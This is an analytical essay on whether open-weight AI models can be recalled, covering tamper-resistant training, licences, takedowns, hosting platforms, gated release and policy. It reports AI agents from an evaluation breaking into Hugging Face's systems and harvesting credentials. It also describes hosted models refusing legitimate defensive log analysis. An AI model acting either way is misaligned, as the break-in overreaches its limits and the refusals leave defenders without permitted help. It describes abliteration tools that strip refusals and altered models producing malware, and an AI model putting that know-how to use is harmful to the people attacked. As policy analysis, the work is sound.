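A defence that attackers can remove can still make the model worse for honest users. TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points in its designers' tests. Hossain and colleagues found a larger loss on a harder test, where the TAR model scored about 18% and the undefended model about 45%. Eight points of that difference came from answers that were not in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

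SEAM does less damage, although estimates differ. Its designers measured an average loss of less than one percentage point. Kuo and colleagues found that a SEAM version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.0% on a single test of general knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the original and 47.4% for a TAR version.

A developer also has to consider what users will want to teach the model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a SEAM model learned four ordinary tasks about as well as the original did, and it kept its abilities after training on 2,000 prompts that sounded sensitive but were harmless. A company that trains models to recognise threats and abuse might have more trouble, because its examples would have to include a great deal of harmful text, and SEAM models are designed to collapse when trained on such text.

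Spectral deformation is the hardest to reconcile with legitimate fine-tuning because it slows all further training. It would block the attacker, but also the hospital that wants to train on its own records and a security researcher who wants to train a backdoor out of the model. A developer could use it on a model that people should be able to run but not adapt, though many people choose open-weight models because they can adapt them.

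Filtering reduces the model's usefulness the least for most users. People with a legitimate interest in the missing subject, such as vaccine researchers, are worse off, but they can recover some of what they need by giving the model the relevant papers. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. A developer who wants this protection must therefore decide which subjects to leave out before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

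## Revocable licences and the removal of published copies

A developer that publishes readable weights can still attach a licence setting out what people may do with them. If the developer later ends the licence, anyone who keeps using the model may be acting unlawfully, but the model will still work. A recall by licence therefore works only if people choose to comply or a court, employer or download site makes them.

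The licence also has to allow a recall. Most licences for open-weight models do not let the developer withdraw permission from someone who has followed the terms. In 2026, several large developers gave up some of the limited powers they had.

### What the licences allow

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that many AI developers use. It grants a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a model a year after releasing it has no right to withdraw permission to use it. People who make derivatives must keep the original notices but can otherwise offer their versions on their own terms.

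OpenRAIL-M is a family of licences written for AI models. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under one of them in 2022. That licence's copyright grant is irrevocable, but the licence bans a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same bans. The developer reserves the right to restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use that breaks the licence, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

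The right to restrict use remotely is of little use when the model is an ordinary file, because the developer has no connection to the machine that runs it. The duty to update is more promising, since it could get willing holders to replace a faulty version with a repaired one. But a hospital could argue that reasonable efforts include several months of testing before it switches. And if the developer withdraws a model without replacing it, the latest version is the withdrawn one, so the duty has no effect.

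Google's first terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, included a similar duty to install updates. Willison (2024), in *21st February 2024*, objected that a main benefit of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. The *Gemma Terms of Use* of 1 April 2026 allow Google to update Gemma but no longer require anyone to install the updates.

Google's Gemma terms, which now cover only the older models, let Google end the agreement if the holder breaks it. The holder must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. Derivatives include any model trained on Gemma's answers to perform like Gemma. The terms therefore apply to distilled copies, which an enclave or a licensed chip cannot control. To enforce them, Google would still have to find such a copy and prove where its training data came from.

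Google may be able to indirectly end permission for a holder of Gemma who has done nothing wrong. Gemma's terms incorporate a list of banned uses, and Google reserved the right to change that list in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, as it stood in 2024. It could ban a use it had come to consider too dangerous and treat anyone who continued that use as in breach. A holder could reply that the terms contain everything the parties agreed "as of the date of acceptance", so a later ban does not apply to them.

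Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also allows termination only for a breach, and the Llama 3.2 licence has the same clause. After termination, the holder must delete and stop using "the Llama Materials". Unlike Google's clause, this one does not mention derivatives. Meta could argue that a fine-tuned Llama still contains most of the original weights. But a holder who had trained the model heavily, or distilled it into a smaller one, would have a reasonable case for keeping the result.

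The *Open Model License Agreement* that NVIDIA issued in October 2025 contained the clause most useful for a recall. It let NVIDIA change the licence at any time to comply with legal and regulatory requirements, and holders had to accept the change or stop using the model and any derivative. If the European Commission had asked NVIDIA to recall a model, the company could arguably have rewritten the licence to forbid use of the model, but it could not have done so merely because its own researchers were worried.

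The same NVIDIA licence ended automatically if a holder removed a safeguard without replacing it with a similar one. An earlier version ended even if the holder replaced the safeguard.

On 2 April 2026, both NVIDIA and Google chose more permissive terms for new releases. NVIDIA's *Open Model Agreement* (2026) has no clause about safeguards and grants an irrevocable licence, but holders lose it if they sue someone for copyright or patent infringement by the model or its output. Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that the new generation of Gemma would use Apache 2.0, so that developers could build on it without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". In *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Google had already called an open-source licence "a powerful guarantee of technology access", but it kept its own terms for Gemma at the time.

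Meta has used both a standard open-source licence and one of its own. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from its larger Muse model, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta wrote a new Muse Model License for the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has limited commercial terms and lets many developers use the model for free.

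| Licence | Can the developer end it for safety reasons without a breach? | Does it cover derivatives? | Must holders update the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | No | Only the duty to keep notices | No |
| OpenRAIL-M | No | Yes, the bans on harmful uses | Reasonable efforts |
| Llama 4 | No | The duty to delete does not mention them | No |
| Gemma terms, April 2026 | No, unless a changed list of banned uses binds existing holders | Yes, including distilled models | No |
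| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Only to comply with the law | Yes | No, but they must accept legally required changes to the licence |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | No | Only the duty to keep notices and pass on the licence | No |

A developer who wants a legal right to recall a model would need to release it under a revocable licence. The licence would have to name the findings that justify ending permission, explain how holders will be notified, require them to delete derivatives as well as the original, and bind anyone who later receives the model. These terms must be in place before release, because people who downloaded the model under an irrevocable licence can keep relying on that licence.

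### Whether the terms bind anyone

A developer can enforce a licence through copyright or contract. Copyright, where it exists, binds everyone, including someone who found the file on a second-hand disk, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

Whether copyright protects model weights at all is unsettled. American copyright law requires a human author and at least a little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work and expense are not enough. Engineers choose a model's training data, design and settings, but a computer calculates the weights, and nobody chooses their individual values. A developer could answer that a photographer doesn't place each grain of a picture either, but still owns the copyright because of how they set up the shot.

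In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine could not be the author of an image. The ruling does not decide whether model weights can be copyrighted, because the applicant named the machine as the sole author, whereas an AI company would point to its engineers. NVIDIA's 2026 agreement describes the licensed material, including learned weights, as a "work of authorship", but that description cannot itself create a copyright.

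If weights have no copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract, so it matters how the holder got the file. Someone who clicked "accept" before downloading has plainly agreed to the terms, but someone who received a copy from a friend may never have seen them. Google tries to bind such people by defining Gemma as the listed models "regardless of the source" and by treating use as acceptance. American courts, however, usually ask whether the person had reasonable notice of the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold people to terms that they could easily have missed when they downloaded a free program.

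Google therefore requires anyone who passes on Gemma to include a copy of the agreement and a text file stating where to find the terms. This works as long as everyone in the chain complies. Once someone posts the weights alone, later recipients have a good argument that they never agreed to the terms.

Enforcement is also harder across national borders. Google's terms require disputes to go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. NVIDIA's agreements do too, but they also let either side ask any court in the world for an urgent order. Such an order could help against a company with an office in a cooperative country. If someone with a copy lives elsewhere and has no assets in the United States, the developer must persuade a local court to act. Courts are generally more willing to enforce a foreign judgment for money than a foreign order to delete a file.

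To enforce a revoked licence, the developer has to know that somebody is still using the model. A public service that offers the model is easy to find, and fingerprints planted during training may help to prove which model it runs. The developer can't see private use. A bank's lawyers may still insist that the bank stop using the model, because an employee or auditor could reveal the use, but an individual using it at home runs almost no risk of being caught.

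### Removing a published model

A developer can try to make copies of a model harder to get, whether or not it has the right to end the licence. This can involve many organisations. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, people could download the weights from Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden, Hugging Face and Microsoft Foundry Models. They could also use the model through Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI.

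1. Meta notifies the hosts. The seven companies that offer the model as a service deserve the first calls, because Muse Spark Open is too big for most people's computers and many users probably reach it through these services. A company that switches it off stops all of its own customers at once. Whether it has to do so depends on the licence and on any contract it has with Meta.

2. Meta deletes the files from its own pages on the download sites. This takes minutes, and it can also stop some existing users. Apple's MLX software, for example, fetches the model directly from Hugging Face, so a new installation would fail. Meta should leave the page itself in place with a notice explaining the problem, since a page that vanishes tells a careless holder nothing.

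3. Meta warns the people who downloaded the model. It can write to those whose names it has, and has to rely on public announcements for everyone else. The warning should identify the affected files by their fingerprints and come with a signature that people can check. Otherwise a prankster could imitate it and get hospitals to shut down a sound model.

4. Meta looks for mirrors, the copies that other people have posted. A search for the original file's fingerprint finds exact copies quickly, but somebody has to look for compressed and fine-tuned versions by name or test them.

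The usual way to remove mirrors from American sites is a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A site that promptly removes the material after a valid notice is protected from liability for its users' infringement, so most sites remove it before any dispute is resolved. The person who posted the copy can send a counter-notice. To keep its protection, the site must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

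Both doubts about licences also apply to this procedure. The sender has to state a good-faith belief that the copy infringes its copyright, so there must be a copyright to infringe. The copying must also be unauthorised. If the developer released the model under Apache 2.0, people have permission to post it, and they keep that permission even if the developer changes its mind.

### Three attempts

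In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, so there was no central site to delete them from. Meta sent takedown notices to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, and some pages came down, including a GitHub page that held only a script for downloading the weights. The torrent continued to circulate, and by mid-March volunteers had a small LLaMA model running on laptops.

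The notices made LLaMA harder to find and probably kept cautious companies away from it, but they came too late to end its use. Meta effectively gave up the attempt when it published the next generation, Llama 2, that July.

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had missed a toxicity test the company required before release. Other people had already copied the files and soon reposted them, and commercial services offered the model to their customers. The licence permitted this, so Microsoft could do nothing more than delete the originals.

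In early November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said it had never intended Gemma for members of the public asking factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, and the weights stayed on the download sites.

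Google withdrew Gemma from one product. This was sensible if the main problem was people mistaking a developer's tool for a reliable source, since most of them would have used Gemma on a website rather than downloaded it. Question-answering services already built on the weights could keep repeating the false allegation. Because the fault was in the model, a service could do this without breaking Google's terms, which gave Google no right to stop a service that followed them.

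### Hosting platforms as a point of removal

Download sites can remove a model whatever its licence, because they have their own rules about what people may post. Hugging Face, the most important of these sites, had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when NVIDIA agreed to buy it in September 2026 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). A model removed from the site becomes much harder for an ordinary developer to find.

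Hugging Face can remove published models, but in July it hosted more than 6,500 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, in the newsletter Transformer. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse requests.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards will help with all of these, but its maker may have designed it for something else. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

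In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same person's other abliterated GLM-5.3 stayed up, as did models by other people with similarly explicit descriptions. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

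If the platform decides largely by how people describe a model, a hostile holder can keep a copy online by giving it an innocuous name. A better rule would be based on what the model does. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests once someone had removed its safeguards. A platform could run tests like these on its most downloaded models, but it could not easily run them on 3 million models.

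Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that taking down altered copies would still have some value, even though determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. A platform can at least stop people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model from downloading one that is ready to use.

NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face gives these decisions to a company with other interests in them. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* that the hosted models will come under NVIDIA's management. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the site would continue to support open models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA's chips. His promise covers access but not how strictly the site will apply its content policy.

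NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run their own models, which gives it a reason to remove as few models as possible. But it needs US export licences for some of its sales, so it may find a government's request harder to refuse than Hugging Face did as an independent company. A developer who wants a model removed will have to ask a firm that also supplies its hardware and may publish competing models.

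### Gated downloads

Some developers require people to identify themselves before downloading a model. The page for Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) presents the licence and a form. Users cannot edit the form after submitting it, and Meta keeps their answers.

The form gives the developer evidence that the person saw and accepted the terms, so a contract is likely to bind that person even if weights have no copyright. It also provides a list of addresses for a recall notice. The list will go out of date as people change jobs, so a developer planning for a recall should ask companies for a shared address, such as their security team's, as well as a name.

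A form alone doesn't prove someone's identity, so the developer could require a passport or company registration, check it against sanctions lists, and refuse anyone who fails. This would deter many casual misusers and make approved people more hesitant to leak a file. The developer could also put a different fingerprint in each person's copy to trace leaks.

A single approved person can defeat the gate by leaking the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. If each of 1,000 approved people were as likely to leak the weights as a sealed site in the earlier illustration, the chance of a leak within a year would be over 99%. Approved users may also legitimately release derivatives, and people who download these will not be on the developer's list unless the licence requires derivatives to be gated too.

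Google reported in April 2026 that people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. The downloads include repeats and automatic ones, so there are far fewer holders than downloads. But even a complete list of everyone who downloaded the original files would miss most of the people using somebody else's variant.

### Who obeys

Nobody appears to have measured how many holders comply when a developer ends a licence or asks them to delete a model. LLaMA and WizardLM-2 offer some indirect evidence about companies. Established sites removed LLaMA pages after Meta asserted its rights, whereas commercial services openly offered WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, because they were entitled to. Two cases cannot prove much, but they fit the expectation that firms with lawyers, customers and a reputation will usually stop offering a withdrawn model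 if the licence requires it, and may well continue if it does not.

A signed contract with each customer works better still. A developer that installs its model at twenty banks can require each bank to keep a register of copies, name a person to receive recall notices, stop using the model within a fixed number of hours of a notice, and certify that it has deleted the files. The developer can also promise a replacement or refund, which removes one of the main reasons to delay. A public licence for anonymous downloaders can include the same duties, but the developer will not know whom to remind.

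A careless company may not notice that its licence has expired. Deleting the original repository may do more than a legal notice in this case, because software that downloads the weights each time it starts will fail, and somebody will have to find out why. A company that keeps an inventory of its software may also discover the expired licence at its next audit. A forgotten copy in an old application will probably run until the application is retired.

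The evidence suggests that people who want an unrestricted model can easily get one. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests, compared with about 600 in 2024. Akerman, a law firm, cites the Heretic tool's own figures of more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads. It also says a Financial Times journalist used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, in an investigation that also included Google's Gemma 3.

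Meta and Google can each terminate their model's licence if the holder breaks its terms. Altering a model does not necessarily break them, but Google's policy forbids people to "allow others to use" Gemma for dangerous or illegal activities, and posting a version that will help anybody write malware is at least close to violating that policy. The counts do not show how many of the altered models break a licence or how often developers have complained about them.

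Thousands of altered models are publicly posted, where a developer can find them with a keyword search and send a notice the same day. They are much easier to find and act against than a private copy on an unknown computer. A developer that claims its licence would let it recall a model should be able to say how many such notices it has sent and how many of the copies were taken down.

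## What users lose when a model can be recalled

Withdrawing a model also affects people who have not misused it. Many of them want weights that nobody can take back, and in July 2026 much of the industry supported them in an open letter organised by Microsoft. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including NVIDIA, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open models, and thought worry about such limits reasonable after what had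 happened to Fable 5 in June.

Many signatories have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers, and smaller firms build products on weights they did not pay to train. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they compare open models only with closed ones, which leaves out sealed models that run on a customer's own machines and are neither open nor closed.

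The case for irrevocable release combines five claims that can be accepted or rejected separately: users need a model nobody can take away; defenders need a model that will not refuse their requests; a recall switch gives its holder too much power; research depends on full access to versions that do not change; and recalling one model does little good while an equally capable one is public.

### Continuity and privacy

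IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, on servers in the United States, to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash, which signed the July letter, estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. If such a model were withdrawn overnight, a company in that position would have no working replacement for months.

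In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says the benefits of open weights include privacy and access to a model version that no provider can change or retire.

Most of this requires only that the model run locally, so a sealed model on the customer's own servers could provide it even if the developer could recall the model. A contract can also require the developer to give a year's notice before retiring a version, except in defined emergencies. That would probably satisfy DoorDash, though not on its current terms. DoorDash and Airbnb told congressional investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

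A contract does not help users who fear the people able to recall the model, such as a foreign ministry worried about another order from Washington, or a newspaper investigating the government that could issue one. A model file that works without anyone's permission is more useful to them than any contract.

Even so, weights that can't be recalled protect users from the developer and from foreign governments much better than from their own government. If Congress barred contractors from using Chinese models in federal work, a contractor's copy of Qwen would still run, but using it for that work would be illegal.

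### Models that refuse to help defenders

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, after which the agents collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents had come from its own evaluation of its models.

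The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face wanted to analyze with AI. It submitted real attack commands and malicious code to hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), on its own hardware. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

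According to Hugging Face's own disclosure, its AI-assisted monitoring had already raised the alarm about the intrusion before GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helped to reconstruct what had happened. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, instead reports the company as saying that it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable local model tested and ready before an incident.

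A recallable model could meet that need if it ran on the defender's hardware and its filters allowed defensive work. The developer would have to approve security teams in advance, because they can't wait for a background check during a break-in, and small firms might never get approval. Investigators often disconnect affected machines from the network. A sealed model with a 24-hour lease would then stop working within a day, so a developer serving such teams would have to offer longer leases and accept a slower recall.

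Attackers can download the same open models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026) cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

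One example on each side cannot show whether defenders or attackers gain more from open weights. But if Z.ai asked everyone to stop using GLM-5.2, Hugging Face might comply, while a bank robber would not. A recall that depends on cooperation can therefore leave defenders worse off than no recall. This is a good argument against ordering a recall over a dangerous ability when hostile users already have readable weights, but it doesn't apply when the developer can stop every copy.

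### Dividing control of the switch

The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. When Jensen Huang shared the letter, he said that open models "enable sovereignty", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A recall switch adds to this concentration because its holder can stop other people's work or threaten to.

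Several organisations can share the power to recall a model. In a threshold signature scheme, each holds a share of a signing key, and a recall order is valid only if enough of them sign. Five parties might hold shares, such as the developer, an association of customers, regulators from two countries and an independent testing institute. Suppose each has a 10% chance in a given year of signing an unjustified order, through pressure or deception, and a 20% chance of failing to sign in time when a recall is needed. If they act independently, the number of signatures required greatly affects both the risk of an unjustified recall and the risk that a needed recall fails.

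| Signatures required, out of five | Chance of an unjustified recall in a year | Chance that a needed recall fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The 10% and 20% figures are invented, but a majority rule will often be a reasonable compromise between requiring one signature and requiring all of them. The assumption that the parties are independent is weak, because if three of the five are American, one government could obtain all the signatures it needs.

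If a model runs on a lease, its use can end because nobody acts. If each renewal needs three signatures, three parties going offline will cause an accidental recall. If stopping the renewals needs three signatures, the model will keep running when those parties go offline. The first arrangement makes more sense for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and the second for one that hospitals depend on.

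A law could also restrict the grounds for a recall. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, proposes a test for governments that want to block a model's release. They should have clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or distribution channel. The same test would suit recalls, and the order against Fable 5 might have failed it, given Anthropic's finding that other models could do the same work.

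Users could also have a right of appeal. An emergency order might lapse after two weeks unless a judge confirms it, and both customers and the developer could give evidence. Appeals are most useful when the recall works by withholding a key or lease, because a court can order the developer to resume service. A successful appeal helps a customer much less if they have already deleted a fine-tuned model.

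Users who distrust every party available to hold the power of recall will still prefer weights that can't be recalled. Dividing that power among several parties requires users to trust that the parties are independent and that the software works as described, while a downloaded file requires neither kind of trust.

### Research on models that stay the same

A researcher who studies a hosted model may be unable to repeat the experiment after the provider retires it. Researchers also cannot use an API to answer some questions, such as which internal calculations lead a model to deceive. UK AISI acknowledges that some safety research, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work, requires access to the weights.

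Researchers need to keep a version of a model and examine it fully, but not all of them need a public download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests giving the weights of high-risk models only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. It also suggests sandboxes, controlled environments where people can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. A sandbox for safety research would have to let people read the model's internal states and fine-tune it, and each added permission gives a dishonest user another way to extract something from it.

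Requiring approval can also exclude useful critics. A student without a university post may find a flaw that the developer missed, and a developer that chooses its own examiners may avoid those likely to criticize it. An outside committee could choose the examiners instead, though it would need funding.

A recall can also remove the evidence of what went wrong. If every copy disappears, outsiders cannot check the developer's explanation or look for the same flaw in other models. A recall plan should therefore leave copies at a few secure laboratories that the developer doesn't control.

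### When an equally able model is already public

Marginal risk is the harm that people can do with a model beyond what they could do with everything else available to them. If Model A can help write malicious software and thousands of people already have Model B, which is just as good at it, recalling Model A will prevent very little of that harm.

The argument applies to abilities that models share, not to faults found in only one of them. If a model contains a backdoor or gives wrong drug doses, a recall is easier to justify when there is a rival model without the fault, because hospitals can switch to it.

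For shared abilities, much depends on how far open models trail closed ones. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates the gap as

gap = D − T,

where D is the date of an open model's release and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 scored 60. In June 2026, then, someone who lost GPT-5.4 could find an open model with a similar overall score, but someone who lost Fable 5 could not.

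Estimates of how far open-weight models lag differed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which follows the best open models available, reports an average lag of four months in general ability since January, up from about three in October 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, evaluated one company's model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

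| Who measured it | Ability | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The most capable since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, cautions that a single number can hide large differences between skills. Web designers who lost Fable 5 in July 2026 had a good substitute in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which appeared on 16 July, but attackers did not. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites. Its results at hacking were much weaker. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi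 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests involving known flaws in a browser component, it never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

These lags give a rough idea of how long a complete recall denies people a closed model's level of ability, which is from the end of the recall until open models catch up. If open models catch up four to seven months after the closed model's release, a recall completed one month after release gains three to six months, and one completed after seven months gains nothing. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems. Even three more months could be valuable if defenders use them for repairs.

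Recalling the best open model would often not delay attackers for long, because a better one may soon be released. GLM-5.2 was the open model best at hacking in June, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July. Even if Z.ai had somehow recalled every copy of GLM-5.2 in June, attackers would have had a better model within weeks.

But a steady supply of open models depends on decisions by a few companies and governments, especially China's. The Jamestown Foundation notes that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and sees signs that Beijing is moving towards tiered controls on releases. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes a Chinese debate about export controls on the country's own models. If China imposed them, a published model could remain the best one available for much longer, so being able to recall it would matter more.

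The marginal-risk argument also has a problem when every developer uses it. If ten developers publish equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that recalling its own would change little, although recalling all ten would change a lot. The sensible response is to coordinate, which is difficult but may be possible. MacCarthy thinks that the United States and China could cooperate on narrow technical dangers, and that the US government would have more leverage if it made access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model.

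A model can also be dangerous while trailing the frontier by six months. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

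### Deciding before the facts are in

Epoch AI published the Firefox result at least a month after GLM-5.3 became public. By then, Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model in response. Keeping a model recallable inconveniences users from the start, but it helps only if the developer later learns something alarming about the model.

Let p be the chance that a serious danger emerges after release, H the harm it would then cause beyond what other available models would cause anyway, and r the share of that harm that a recall would prevent. If c is everything users and the developer lose by making the model recallable, measured in the same units as H, then recallability is worth having when

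p × r × H > c.

Suppose p is 5%. A recall that prevents 80% of the harm is worthwhile if H is more than 25 times c. If hostile holders would cause most of the harm and a recall would prevent only 10% of it, H must be more than 200 times c. If an equally capable model is public, H is smaller, perhaps close to zero.

Nobody knows these numbers well, but the formula shows where people disagree. Supporters of open weights tend to think that H is small for present models and c is large. People who worry about biological weapons think H could be enormous, so that even a small p justifies considerable inconvenience. Both sides can also doubt a particular scheme because its r is low. If a developer imposes leases and paperwork on honest users but cannot stop an attacker, users bear most of c and the scheme prevents little harm.

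Buytaert, who favours open weights, accepts that if a model could cause a catastrophe, its release might be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over it. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had this ability, but he expected that one eventually would.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose deciding how widely to release each model based on the evidence that it is safe. Most models could remain openly downloadable. Models above a set danger threshold would be released only to verified users or in sandboxes, and some might be too dangerous to release even in these ways. Government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology would develop the thresholds and tests.

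Tiered release reduces the need for recalls by keeping the most dangerous weights out of general circulation. It also avoids putting controls on small, low-risk models, where they would achieve little. A developer can move a restricted model into the open tier when defences improve, but it cannot move back a model that was placed there by mistake.

No common thresholds exist yet. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model did not add substantially to existing dangers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. A careful developer can therefore bear the expense and delay of a tiered system while a less careful one supplies the market.

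### American policy since 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, considered whether to restrict access to model weights, monitor the risks or promote openness. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out the case for each. Restrictions could keep dangerous models from hostile states and criminals, but they would hamper safety research and push investment abroad, and the danger would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. The agency recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act if the evidence changed.

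In January 2025, the Trump administration withdrew the executive order that had commissioned the report, and that July it encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan. The administration has been less welcoming to Chinese ones. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist in 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later raised the possibility of sanctions.

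In 2026 the administration also began reviewing powerful models before release, under a nominally voluntary programme that apparently leaves out open weights. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants the administration to review them too and ban any model that fails. Critics reply that a review is pointless when users can remove the safeguards afterwards. He answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. That is true, but the provider of a closed model can monitor the fine-tuning and refuse it.

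MacCarthy has a better answer on enforcement. He argues that a ban could be enforced against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary businesses even if criminals kept copies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has taken a similar position. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", denied ever supporting a ban, and asked the government to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

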